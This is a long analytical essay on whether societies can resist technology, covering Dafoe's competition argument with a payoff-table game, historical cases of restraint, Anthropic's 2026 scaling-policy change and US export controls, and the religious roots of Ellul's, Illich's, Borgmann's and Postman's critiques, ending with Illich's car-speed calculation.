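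Andrew Feenberg argues that the accepted standards for a technology, which he calls its "technical code", reflect past decisions about whose interests count. His best example is the steamboat. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people on American rivers throughout the first half of the nineteenth century. Engineers knew how to build safer boilers, but the owners didn't want to pay for them. Congress passed an effective law in 1852, and explosions became much rarer. Eventually people saw safety as part of what a boiler was, not as a loss of efficiency. Feenberg also cites the Minitel, a small terminal that the French telephone service gave to households in the 1980s for looking up information. Users began sending each other messages on it, many of them flirtatious, and the engineers had to adapt the network.

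Feenberg concludes that ordinary people could regularly take part in design as workers, patients or users, without waiting for disasters. His cases are good evidence that people can redesign a technology for reasons other than output. They are weaker evidence that people could do without one, because Americans chose between kinds of steamboat but were given no choice about using steam.

The steamboat law also worked because it applied to every owner on the river. An owner who paid for a thicker boiler on his own would have had to raise his fares, and passengers had kept buying the cheaper tickets for years.

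### Why determinism looks truer from a distance

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, tried to reconcile the two camps in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He noted that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of abuse, to dismiss claims without testing them. He thought Ellul's side and the sociologists could both be right about different things, and that they differed mainly in scale. Someone who studies the steamboat law month by month finds lobbying, accidents and luck, but a comparison of the industrial countries of 1800 with those of 1900 shows steam engines in all of them.

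Dafoe proposed a cause for this pattern, which he called "military–economic adaptationism". Societies arrange their tools and institutions in many ways and for many reasons, but some arrangements produce more wealth or stronger armies. Societies with weaker arrangements then copy the stronger ones, submit to them or disappear. Over time, the surviving societies come to resemble each other in whatever helps them compete, even if nobody in them set out to be efficient. Dafoe treats this as a special case of a wider theory in which taste, law, religion and other forces can also select among technologies. The sociologists describe what happens when military and economic pressure leaves people some choice.

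This is a better argument than any Ellul gave for his own conclusion. It explains why people might adopt a technology that all of them dislike, without treating efficiency as a force in its own right. It also predicts, as Ellul doesn't, that people should have more choice wherever competition is weaker.

There is some evidence for this prediction. *Technological change and the international system* examines how states have adopted technology over the past two hundred years. It finds that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among states, which gave each more reason to fear attack or coercion. Changes in concentration came before the changes in adoption, and governments' policies to speed up adoption were also linked to worries about growing competition. The evidence is observational, so other causes may be at work. But political developments seem to have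 changed the pace of technical progress here, which is hard to reconcile with Ellul's 1954 statement that they don't condition it.

Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe extended the argument from tools to governments in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). They argue that competition among states shapes how each is organised internally, and that new technology changes which kinds of organisation do well. The rise of the modern state is a plausible example. Spruyt argues in *Institutional selection in international relations* (1994) that sovereign territorial states rationalised their economies, down to their weights and measures, and were better able to wage war, which gave them an advantage over rivals such as leagues of trading cities. On this view, the winning form of government won't necessarily be good for the people who live under it. States that needed mass armies and tax-paying workers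 had a reason to treat both fairly well, and another technology could remove that reason.

Selection arguments have a weakness, though, because the winners write most of the evidence. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas collects examples of premodern societies that took surprising technical paths, such as Cahokia, the North American city that built a large, hierarchical society without writing. He warns against survivorship bias and against theories that become "functionally unfalsifiable" because their supporters dismiss every awkward case. He also points out that well-equipped states sometimes lost to rivals without their technology, as in the collapse at the end of the Bronze Age. A determinist can reply, as the economist Robert Heilbroner argued, that technical change became much more predictable once capitalism was directing it. That is plausible, but it limits the theory to a couple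 of centuries and to societies that have competed with each other throughout that time.

### How competition can compel adoption

A simple game shows how this compulsion works. Two rivals, A and B, which could be firms or states, each decide whether to adopt a new technology. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
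| **A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to abstain, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by abstaining, so A should adopt. If A expects B to adopt, A gets 2 by adopting and only 1 by abstaining, so A should still adopt. B reasons the same way, so both adopt and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had abstained. This can happen without the technology having aims of its own and without either player being confused or wicked. Either player could truthfully say that they adopted the technology because they had no choice.

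Now suppose they sign an agreement and a court fines anyone who breaks it. With a fine of *f*, adopting yields 4 − *f* and abstaining yields 3 if the other side abstains. If the other side adopts, the payoffs are 2 − *f* and 1. Any fine above 1 makes abstaining the better choice in both cases. Both sides then abstain, even though the players and the technology are the same.

The fine has to be likely as well as large. If the court catches only one violation in four, the fine must be above 4 to have the same effect on a player who cares about the average result. This is why arms-control negotiators argue so much about inspections.

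Agreements can hold without a court to enforce them. Suppose the game repeats every year, and each side abstains until the other adopts, then never abstains again. Let *d* be the value of a payoff next year relative to the same payoff this year. Abstaining forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Adopting now brings 4 this year and 2 every year afterwards, which is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Abstaining is at least as good whenever *d* is 1/2 or more. So rivals may restrain themselves if they are patient and can see what the other is doing, but they won't if they think this year will settle everything.

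All of this depends on the payoffs. If a lone adopter got 2.5 instead of 4, neither side would want to adopt first, and a believable promise would be enough for both to hold back. So a case of restraint counts against the claim about competition only if the side that held back would have gained by adopting.

### When people have held back

Several writers have collected cases of restraint, mostly in reply to the view that nobody could slow down AI. Katja Grace's essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) lists human cloning, geoengineering and gene drives, among many others. Her organisation, AI Impacts, later began a "Resisted Technological Temptations" project on technologies that people did not pursue even though they could have and had strong incentives to. The requirement of strong incentives excludes many popular examples.

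Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, after a campaign about noise and pollution, and regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land two years later. The United States gave up very little. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but only their own national airlines bought it, so the two countries that built the aircraft did worse than the one that abstained.

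Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is the most famous case and perhaps the most misleading. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin wrote that the shoguns, after uniting the country, limited gunmaking to a few places and controlled the orders, until warriors had gone back to the sword. Historians of Japan have doubted much of this. David Howell showed in a 2009 article that farmers kept many guns, perhaps more than the samurai did, to use against boar and deer. The Japanese did stop improving guns for war, but they had hardly any wars. The shoguns had beaten their rivals at home, and no foreign power seriously threatened them for two centuries. Soon after American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords were buying and making modern weapons. Dafoe's mechanism explains both the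 long pause and its end.

Biological weapons look like a harder test, because states were competing fiercely when they renounced them. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the treaty banning these weapons came into force in 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people on a larger programme than before, as the game predicts when the chance of a fine is close to zero. But the United States didn't restart its own programme, and it doesn't seem to have suffered for it. American officials had concluded that germs were unreliable weapons for a country that already had nuclear ones, and that cheap weapons of mass destruction mainly helped poorer enemies. The incentive to keep biological weapons was therefore already weak, though moral revulsion made the decision easier.

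Moral objections played a larger part in restraining human germline editing, which changes genes that children will pass on. A 2020 survey led by the philosopher Françoise Baylis found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui had done it anyway in 2018, and a court sent him to prison for three years. Restraint has mostly held since then, but the temptation has been modest because most couples who risk passing on a disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one. That restraint will face a harder test if editing becomes safe and parents believe it gives their children an advantage.

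The Amish have resisted much stronger incentives. Their church districts, of perhaps 20 to 40 families each, agree on rules about technology and review them regularly, considering mainly how a device would affect the community. Many districts forbid a telephone in the house but allow one in a shed down the lane, and most forbid members to own a car but let them hire a driver. Nearly all refuse electricity from the public grid. Amish communities have done so for about a century while growing to some 400,000 people, although Ellul wrote that a modern community couldn't refuse a power line.

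An Amish member who breaks the rules after baptism may be shunned by family and neighbours, a severe penalty that is hard to avoid in a small district. The Amish also don't have to match anyone's army, because the country they live in defends them. Only the economic half of Dafoe's mechanism applies to them, and even that has pushed many of them out of farming and into small businesses. Their example refutes the claim that nobody can refuse technology, but it gives little reason to think that a state with armed neighbours could do the same.

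### Two decisions about AI in 2026

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic described its own situation in almost the same terms as the game. Since 2023 its safety policy had implied that it would stop developing or releasing more powerful models if it couldn't keep the risks acceptably low. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped this commitment, a change it described as "driven by a collective action problem". According to the policy, if one developer paused and the others did not, the least careful would "set the pace". One of Anthropic's executives told *TIME*, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

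An appendix lists the circumstances in which Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model. One is a clear lead over everyone else. Another is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case it would hold back until it matched them. In these situations, holding back wouldn't leave Anthropic with the 1 in the table. The promise should be conditional in a game like this, but Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions apply, and nobody can fine it for changing its mind.

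This does not prove that competition compelled the company. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". In a separate explanation, Anthropic (2026) also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It had put an earlier set of safeguards in place alone, at reasonable cost, and it kept them. A company that says its rivals leave it no choice also has an interest in being believed. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it simply broke its word.

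In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They note that a footnote in the old policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones. The old policy started from strict safeguards and allowed exceptions, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones if others do the same. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. Still, they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would help make each company's prediction about the others come true.

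Four months later the US government restricted access to Anthropic's AI models, which no competitor could do. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, the company disabled both models for everybody that night (Kahn, 2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards against a cybersecurity risk that Amazon researchers had found. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

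The intervention also changed what other companies did. On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the wider release followed after officials approved it in July. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the "voluntary" arrangement had become compulsory in practice. In October, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, that the government had still not released its framework, so the public did not know which models it covered.

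People disagree about the motive. The government cited security, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate. But the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over the military use of its models, and had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the new system "arbitrary" and reports the suspicion that officials wanted to punish Anthropic more than they feared the model.

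### Could anything prove Ellul wrong?

Ellul claims that states fail when they intervene for moral reasons, and that when they succeed they are using a technique of their own. This fits the June withdrawal however one describes it. After the event, a follower of Ellul could say that the intervention was in vain because the models came back within three weeks, or that it produced better safeguards and so one technique corrected another. If officials really wanted to punish a critic, and succeeded, the follower could say they were using a political technique. But the follower could not have used the theory on June 11 to predict which of these explanations would be needed.

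The February decision is no better as a test of Ellul's thesis. Anthropic gave up its commitment, which looks like a moral scruple giving way to technique. If the company had kept the commitment and later paused, Ellul could have called the pause futile if rivals overtook it, or sound risk management if they didn't.

A careful version of Ellul's claim can be tested if its terms are fixed in advance. A single case would refute it if a government gave up a technology that clearly makes its users richer or stronger, the officials' own records showed mainly moral reasons, and the country went without the technology for a generation and found no equivalent substitute. None of the examples above quite qualifies. The incentives were weak for supersonic airliners and biological weapons, and have been weak so far for germline editing. The Tokugawa shoguns had mostly political reasons, and the Amish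 are not a state. These examples therefore don't refute the careful version, but they are few and most of them hardly test it.

Dafoe's account is easier to prove wrong. It implies that restraint should last where competition is weak or somebody can enforce an agreement, and fail elsewhere. The US government has now shown that it can enforce restraint on American AI companies, and in principle it could have made a pause as binding on all of them as the steamboat law was on shipowners. It has no such power over Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. If Dafoe is right, American officials will find it hard to keep strict controls in place once they believe that a foreign rival is catching up, unless the two governments reach an agreement that each can check. If they keep the controls anyway for many years, despite real disadvantages, that would be evidence against his account.

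## Do the critiques depend on religious belief?

Ellul, Illich and Borgmann were Christians, and Postman, who was Jewish, thought a society needs something like a religion to give it direction. Readers who don't share these beliefs can still accept an argument whose author had religious motives, unless the argument itself needs a religious premise or a religious standard of what is good. Relying on religion is a bigger problem for Ellul than for the others, because he makes the largest claims and often gives little evidence for them.

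### Two series of books

Ellul wrote about thirty books of sociology and history, and about as many on theology, ethics and the Bible. In *Theology of Technique*, the French pastor and philosopher Rognon (2024) says that none of the sociological books mentions the Bible or Ellul's faith. This is nearly true, although the 1964 foreword to *The Technological Society* briefly mentions God. But Ellul planned the two series together. Goddard writes in *Jacques Ellul's Theological Writings* that Ellul called them a "composition in counterpoint", in which he used each series to answer the other.

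Ellul adopted this method because of his experience as a student. Reading Marx had helped him understand why his father couldn't find work, but hadn't answered his questions about death and love. After he converted to Christianity, he "absolutely refused to abandon either one". He didn't try to combine them, because he thought Marxism displaced Christianity in every form of Christian Marxism. Rognon traces this attitude to the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. Hegel expected opposites to resolve into something higher, but Kierkegaard thought the tension between them lasted for life. Ellul thought a Christian is always subject to technique and always being freed from it, and that no theory can remove this conflict.

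*The Political Illusion* (1965) and *The Politics of God and the Politics of Man* (1966) show how Ellul paired sociology with theology. *The Political Illusion* argues that voters and ministers believe they direct the state, while officials and technical requirements settle most of what it does. *The Politics of God* studies the Second Book of Kings, in which rulers scheme and go to war while prophets tell them what they are really doing. The American ethicist Gill explains in *Jacques Ellul* that Ellul's prophet offers no solution and leaves the king to decide. *The Politics of God* ends with a meditation on uselessness, where Ellul says that God asks people to act even though he doesn't need what they do. This gives them a reason to act politically even if, as the sociological book argues, political action doesn't control events.

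Commentators disagree about which of Ellul's books is the theological response to *The Technological Society*. Rognon chooses *The Ethics of Freedom*, while Goddard chooses *The Meaning of the City* (1970), as does Temple in *Jacques Ellul on Revolution* (1972). Temple also argues that Ellul's social analysis of revolution depends directly on his theology, and that readers need the theological books to understand what he means by words such as "propaganda". She thinks he kept the theological and sociological books separate partly for practical reasons and partly to reach people who wouldn't read theology. But she concedes that he wanted the sociological books to stand on their own, so his defenders can't fairly answer every criticism by saying that he meant something theological.

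### From Cain's city to the New Jerusalem

Ellul begins *The Meaning of the City* with Cain, the first murderer. In Genesis, God condemns Cain to wander for killing his brother, but puts a mark on him so that nobody will kill him. Instead of relying on the mark, Cain settles down and builds a city. In the words Haskett quotes in *Ellul's City in Scripture and Poetry*, "he substituted his own security for God's". Ellul sees every later city as a repetition of this act. The builders of Babel want a tower and a name of their own so that they won't be scattered. Nineveh is a city of war, and even Solomon builds because he trusts wealth and power more than God.

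Ellul concludes that "the city is cursed", but the Bible begins in a garden and ends in a city, the New Jerusalem, which comes down from heaven in the Book of Revelation. On Ellul's reading, God takes the city, which people built in order to do without him, and gives it back to them remade instead of returning them to Eden. They can't build this new city themselves. In the meantime they have to live in the cities they have, and Ellul quotes the prophet Jeremiah, who told the exiles in Babylon to seek the welfare of the place where they were captives.

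The same story explains where technique comes from. In Gill's interview *Jacques Ellul*, published in *Christianity Today*, Ellul says that the trees in Eden gave their fruit spontaneously and that Adam's work there was not a necessity. After the Fall, people have to feed and protect themselves, so they need methods. Ellul calls this condition "necessity" and contrasts it with freedom, which comes from God. The last chapter of *The Technological Society* uses the same word without mentioning Eden, saying that people have escaped from hunger, heat and cold only to fall under an "artificial necessity" that is just as harsh but harder to see. An unbeliever can read this as a comment on office hours and traffic, but someone who has read both books will also think of Cain, who lost his freedom even though his walls kept him safe.

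Christians don't have to read the Bible in this way. In Exodus, God fills the craftsman Bezalel with his spirit to work in gold, stone and wood, and Noah survives the flood in a ship built to God's measurements. Ellul largely taught himself theology, and Goddard notes that scholars who prefer historical methods rarely use Ellul's studies of scripture. Wauzzinski (1994), in *Technological Pessimism*, complains in a Christian journal that pessimists like Ellul never weigh the benefits of technique against the harm.

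### Technique as something sacred

Ellul thought that people used to find the sacred in forests, storms and rivers, and that technique destroyed this by explaining these things and putting them to use. He also thought that people can't live without something sacred, so they came to revere technique instead. Rognon cites a passage in *The New Demons* where Ellul says that "the sacred transferred onto technique" enslaves people, rather than technique itself. People who revere technique give up time, friendships and spontaneity for efficiency, and they treat criticism of technique as a kind of sacrilege.

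Much of this is a claim about behaviour, and it doesn't fit most devices well. People return faulty telephones, sue car makers and laugh at new gadgets, and nobody is shocked. The claim fits belief in progress better. Many people who readily complain about their own computer become uneasy when someone suggests stopping a whole line of research.

Ellul's remedy is to see technique as an ordinary means again. Ted Lewis reports in the Ellul Forum (2022) that Ellul argued similarly about the state, saying that people who see it as papers, files, typewriters and offices are much less ready to sacrifice lives to it. But this remedy works only if reverence is what keeps people attached to technique. If Dafoe is right that competition drives adoption, a general who feels no reverence for missiles will still buy them when his rivals do.

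### Non-power

Ellul advocates an ethic of "non-power", which means choosing not to do something one is able to do. A country that could build an atomic bomb and declines to may be practising non-power, but one without the money or the physicists to build it is merely powerless. Ellul's model is Jesus, who in the Gospels could have called on angels to prevent his arrest but did not. Ellul wants people to break "Gabor's law", named after the physicist Dennis Gabor, which holds that whatever people can do technically, they will do.

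Ellul's fullest account is in *Theology and Technique* (Ellul, Gill and colleagues, 2024). He drafted it in the 1970s but never published it. After his death, his family and a group of scholars assembled the text from his outline, essays and notes. Rognon's fairly modest examples of non-power include driving more slowly than the car allows, refusing to compete at work, teaching children to cooperate, and leaving an innovation alone when its effects are uncertain.

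Ellul distinguished non-power from non-violence, which he thought its supporters often mistakenly defended by pointing to its success. Admirers of Gandhi, for example, point out that non-violence defeated the British. But people who choose non-violence because it works have the same reason to choose violence whenever violence works better. Ellul wanted Christians to admit that non-power is inefficient and to practise it because it is good.

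This is hard to reconcile with another of his statements, that "only non-power has a chance to save the world", which is a claim about results. Both could be true. People with close friends tend to live longer, but someone who cultivates friends in order to live longer may not end up with any. Similarly, non-power might save the world only if people practised it for some other reason. Ellul would still need evidence that it would save the world, and he can't easily ask for any without judging non-power by its efficiency.

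A second difficulty is that non-power may harm people who did not choose it. In the game described earlier, where two rivals decide whether to adopt a technology, non-power means abstaining whatever the other side does and accepting the worst outcome if the other side adopts it. Ellul accepts this for individuals, even when their own lives are at stake. But a government that did the same would accept that risk for millions of citizens, many of whom would have refused.

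An unbeliever can adopt part of Ellul's ethic of restraint. Leaving an uncertain innovation alone is ordinary caution, which people can defend by its consequences. Unconditional restraint requires the belief that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, and many secular philosophers share that belief. But they lack Ellul's reason for confidence that a person who loses everything through such restraint hasn't acted in vain.

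### What an unbeliever can accept

Several premises of Ellul's sociology need no theology:

- Organisations that have settled on one measure tend to adopt whatever method scores best on it.
- New methods cause problems, and people usually deal with these by adding more methods.
- People who depend on a large technical system can't easily keep its benefits and refuse its costs.
- A firm or state that refuses a useful method may lose to one that adopts it.

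Believers and unbelievers can test these claims against the same evidence. The history of Ellul's ideas also suggests that the diagnosis doesn't need faith. He told Gill that a Christian friend, Jean Bosc, gave his theology its direction, but that the main influence on his sociology was Bernard Charbonneau, whom he had met at school when he was about fourteen. Charbonneau was an agnostic, and by the 1930s he was criticising technical society in much the same terms as Ellul. The two men talked constantly, so their agreement does little to show that they were right. But Charbonneau's example does show that someone can accept the diagnosis without being religious, and Wauzzinski is a Christian who doesn't accept it.

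In *The Ethics of Freedom*, however, Ellul uses a religious premise to explain events. He says he examined the social, economic, psychological and legal sides of political power, and they still seemed too small to account for its force. He concluded that "another power intervenes", and that the same is true of money and technology. According to Lewis in the Ellul Forum, he meant something like the "principalities and powers" of Paul's letters, though his view of what these were changed over the years. This step is unnecessary, because budgets, careers, sunk investments and fear of rivals already explain a good deal of technology's hold on people, and whatever they leave unexplained is weak evidence for a spiritual power.

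Ellul's standard of freedom is a harder case. As a Christian, he thought of freedom as liberation from oneself through reliance on God, rather than as the ability to act without hindrance. *The Technological Society* doesn't openly rely on this definition, and many of its complaints also make sense under an ordinary one. For example, a clerk whose decisions don't affect his work or his town is less free than he could be.

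But the ordinary standard also counts in technique's favour. Washing machines gave people, mostly women, hours of their week back, and antibiotics let many people live long enough to make choices. Ellul treats such gains as the exchange of one necessity for another. One way to show that the exchange is bad overall would be to weigh the gains against the losses, but he thought nobody could do that. Another would be to argue that the security people provide for themselves is the wrong kind, which is the lesson he draws from Cain. His sociology seems to depend most heavily on his theology here. An unbeliever can agree with much of what he says about the harms of technique and still have no reason to think that they outweigh the benefits.

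Whether hope needs God depends on how much of the sociology is true. If nobody can steer technology, help has to come from outside the system. But Congress passed laws that made steamboats safer, and people who think such laws can work again have ordinary political grounds for hope. Ellul's hope didn't depend on any sign of success. Rognon thinks this hope allowed Ellul to study such a bleak world for so long without giving up.

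### Was the sociology written to make room for grace?

Critics can turn this last point against Ellul. Someone who believes that only God can set people free has a motive to describe a society that people can't free themselves from. Ellul told Chastenet in an interview that he described "a world without exit" while convinced that God accompanies people through history. Gill, who admires him, says Ellul "takes everything away" from his readers and then gives it back in a vision of hope. A reviewer for *Reason*, the libertarian magazine, thought a personal philosophy dominated what *The Technological Society* presented as sociology, and that Ellul wouldn't admit to having a thesis.

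In the 1964 foreword, Ellul replies that he had not set out to prove anything. Of the three things he thought could prove his forecast wrong, only an act of God involves grace, and he left it out of the analysis. The last chapter also attacks humanists such as Henri Bergson, and Catholics such as the philosopher Emmanuel Mounier, for thinking that an "additional quantity of soul" would give people back control. These attacks suggest that the book wasn't meant to win converts, but they don't settle the question. Ellul's main modern teacher in theology was Karl Barth, who distrusted religious effort as much as any other human effort, and a follower of Barth might well dismiss Mounier's remedy to make room for grace.

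Ellul gave a better answer in an interview that Gill quotes. He said he had learned from Marx that people do nothing as long as they think things will sort themselves out, and begin to act when their situation looks hopeless. That is a secular reason for writing a bleak book, but it doesn't make the book more reliable, because an author who wants to alarm readers may exaggerate as much as one who wants to convert them.

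None of this refutes a claim that Ellul supports with evidence. His account of French police files should be judged by the facts about those files, whatever he hoped readers would do next. His motives matter more when he asks readers to trust him, as when he says that progress raises larger problems than it solves. He never compared the two sets of problems, and he had both a religious and a political reason to believe the claim.

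### Illich, Borgmann and Postman

Illich told his interviewer in 1988 that Western culture could be fully explained only as a corruption of the New Testament, as Cayley recalls in *Christ and Anti-Christ*. He developed the idea in *The Rivers North of the Future* (2005), a book of interviews, although he insisted that he was "no theologian", according to *On walking away from Christianity* (2022). His main example is the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps a wounded stranger from a hostile people when no custom requires it. Illich thought that the Church spoiled this free act by organising it. Early Christian households had kept a mattress and some bread ready for strangers, and when bishops opened hostels in the fourth century, the preacher John Chrysostom warned that families would lose the habit. *A Competition of Corruptions* (2023) traces the modern welfare state back to such institutions.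 Historians can check this history, and it is too narrow, since Muslim rulers and donors also founded great hospitals. Calling the result a corruption requires the further belief that the Samaritan's freedom matters more than reliable care, and an injured person may prefer reliable care. But in his books of the 1970s Illich judges schools and medicine mainly by their results, so a reader can accept those arguments and reject his claim about Christianity.

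Borgmann, a Catholic, kept most of his religious argument for *Power Failure* (2003), which he addressed to fellow Christians. He argued that technology makes Christianity harder to live by, though it doesn't disprove it. Grace is something people receive without earning or planning it, and a life in which they control as much as possible leaves few occasions to notice it. He recommended reading together and eating together, which for a Catholic lead naturally to scripture and the Mass. His theory of the device paradigm, published nearly twenty years earlier, doesn't depend on this argument, since anyone can compare a thermostat with a wood fire. Faith gave Borgmann a reason to think that the best shared activities respond to something real, whereas an unbeliever has to defend them as part of a good human life.

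Postman thought people need a "narrative", a story about where they came from and where they are going that gives purpose to their rules and efforts. In *Technopoly* he argued that Americans had lost confidence in their older stories and had only technical progress to replace them. *The End of Education* (1995) calls such stories "gods" and suggests several for schools to teach, including the Earth as a spaceship in our care and America as an unfinished experiment. None of them requires belief in God, and Postman judged them less by whether they were true than by whether they gave people an identity, a community and a basis for moral conduct. Of the four critiques, his depends least on religious belief, but Ellul's objection to tactical non-violence also applies to it. Someone who adopts a story because it is useful can drop it for a more useful one, and the traditions Postman admired guided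 people who believed they were true.

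## When does a tool start working against its users?

Ivan Illich thought that most tools help people up to a certain size, speed or power and harm them beyond it. If he was right, a society needn't accept or reject technology as a whole, but it does have to know at what point a tool starts to do harm.

### What counts as a tool

In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich uses "tool" for anything people have deliberately designed for a purpose, from brooms and power stations to school curricula and marriage laws. Ill Will's *Illich as Revolutionary* suggests that he preferred this word to "technology" because it could include services such as schooling and implied that people could change things piece by piece, whereas "technology" sounds intractable.

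A tool is convivial, in his sense, to the extent that it meets these conditions:

- Anybody can use it easily, as often or as seldom as they like.
- Its users choose what to use it for.
- One person's use doesn't prevent others from using it equally.
- Nobody needs a certificate to use it.
- Nobody has to use it.

The telephone was one of Illich's favourite examples of a convivial tool. Anyone with a coin could ring whomever they liked, to do business or pick a quarrel, and no official could decide what they said. He also counted the post, public libraries and Mexican street markets as convivial, so a tool could qualify whether it was simple or advanced. But he considered multilane highways, strip mines and compulsory school systems destructive no matter who owned them. He thought a convivial society could still have some tools that didn't qualify, such as some fast trains and even television,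 as long as they didn't crowd out everything else.

The last condition is harder to apply than it looks, because it depends on what other people do. Illich called the alphabet "almost ideally convivial" because people could take it or leave it. But an adult who can't read has great trouble finding work or dealing with officials in a modern city, because nearly everyone else can read. A tool can therefore become compulsory simply by becoming popular. The conditions describe a tool's place in a particular society, so a tool that meets them today may not in thirty years.

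### The two watersheds

Illich argued that institutions tend to pass two turning points, or "watersheds". At the first, new knowledge solves a clear problem and people can measure the improvement. That success leads the institution to keep growing until it reaches the second, where further growth does more harm than good.

Illich's main example is medicine. He put its first watershed around 1913, when a patient with a common disease began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. Cities purified their water and controlled rats, and doctors could cure syphilis. Illich cites no source for his claim about the patient's chances, which resembles a quip usually attributed to the Harvard biochemist Lawrence Henderson.

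Illich put the second watershed in the mid-1950s, though he didn't insist on the date of either watershed. By then, he says, medical treatment was breeding drug-resistant microbes, and hospitals were spending heavily to keep very sick people alive on machines. Professionals had also pushed mothers, aunts and neighbours out of the care of the pregnant and the dying, which created demand faster than the professionals could meet it.

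"More harm than good" can mean that further use of a tool does harm, or that society would be better off without the tool. An invented formula shows the difference. Suppose that *x* units of medical care give a society a net health benefit of 12*x* − *x*². The benefit peaks at 36 with 6 units, and a seventh unit reduces it to 35. But the society is worse off than it would be with no medicine only beyond 12 units. Between 6 and 12 units, it should cut back on medicine, but abolishing it would make health worse. Illich defines the second watershed in the first sense, by the effect of further growth, but he often writes as though medicine had passed the later point as well, as when he calls it "a major threat to health".

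### Six threats

Illich lists six threats from tools that have grown too far. He keeps them separate because a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. For example, electricity could be clean and equally shared but still leave people unable to do much without power tools.

The first is damage to the natural environment. Illich had watched smog settle on Mexico City within a couple of years, and he thought antipollution devices could work only if total production fell. He was wrong about much of the smog. Mexico City now has more cars than in the early 1990s, but its air is cleaner, largely because of catalytic converters and better fuel. Carbon dioxide fits his argument better, since the world now emits more than twice as much of it from fossil fuels as it did in 1973.

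The second threat is radical monopoly, in which people can no longer meet a need without a certain type of product. The third is "overprogramming", in which complicated tools force people to spend more of their lives being taught. Latin American squatters knew how to build their own houses, but governments refused permits to anyone without an architect's plan. Venezuela and Brazil moved some squatters into tower blocks, where social workers had to teach them not to keep pigs on eleventh-floor balconies.

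The fourth is polarisation, the concentration of power in fewer hands as tools get bigger. On a building site in Guatemala, only the engineer had an air-conditioned trailer and a flight to the capital, because only his time seemed valuable enough. The fifth is obsolescence. New models make people dissatisfied with what they have, and when everything changes quickly, courts and communities can't rely on precedent. The sixth is frustration, which arises when a tool defeats its own purpose. Illich's main example is the car.

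### Radical monopoly

An ordinary monopoly belongs to one company or brand. Coca-Cola might dominate the market for soft drinks in Nicaragua, but a thirsty Nicaraguan could still drink beer or water. Illich would call the monopoly radical only if thirsty people had no real alternative to Coke.

Cars had a radical monopoly in Los Angeles because they had made it impractical to get around on foot or by bicycle, whether people drove Fords or Chevrolets. Even if a court split Ford into ten companies, walking would be no more practical. Competition might even make it harder by lowering car prices and putting more cars on the road. Illich had similar doubts about consumer protection, since safer cars and wider roads would deepen everyone's dependence on driving.

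Law and custom can create a radical monopoly too. A generation before Illich wrote, Mexican families buried their own dead, and the only professionals they needed were a gravedigger and a priest. In the 1960s funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and began selling packages with a casket, a service and embalming. Legislators were then starting to require families to use an undertaker. In *Energy and Equity*, Illich (1973) writes that many Latin Americans had always gone barefoot or worn sandals, until schools and public offices in some countries began turning away anyone without shoes.

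Every successful product displaces something, but a radical monopoly exists only when the alternative has become worse, not merely less popular. Electric light replaced candles in most homes, but anyone who prefers candles can still use them as well as people did in 1850. By contrast, someone who wants to walk to work in a city built for cars is worse off than a walker was before the cars came.

This also explains why people rarely escape one by themselves. "Many more people are against cars than are against driving them," Illich wrote. A driver who gives up his car barely reduces the traffic, and he still has to live in a city without decent pavements. As in the game between two rivals described earlier, individual restraint fails, but a rule that binds everybody can work.

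Some radical monopolies are worth having. Illich wanted to protect people from laws that imposed schooling and vaccination. But compulsory schooling helped get children out of factories, and a vaccination campaign that sometimes used force had rid the world of smallpox by 1980.

### How fast is a car?

Illich's best-known calculation is in *Energy and Equity*. He says that the model American man devotes more than 1,600 hours a year to his car, including the hours he works to pay for it, and travels 7,500 miles. This is 4.7 miles an hour, not much faster than walking. In general,

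effective speed = *D* / (*T* + *C*/*w*)

where *D* is the distance travelled in a year, *T* the hours spent travelling, *C* the yearly cost and *w* the traveller's hourly pay after tax.

Illich doesn't break down the 1,600 hours, and the figure looks too high. At 25 miles an hour, 7,500 miles takes 300 hours. If parking and waiting take another 100, 1,200 hours remain for earning the money to pay for the car. Ordinary American workers earned about $4 an hour in 1973, so the man would have spent $4,800 a year on his car, more than a typical new one cost. If he spent $1,500, which is more plausible, he would have worked 375 hours for it and averaged just under 10 miles an hour, about the speed of a bicycle.

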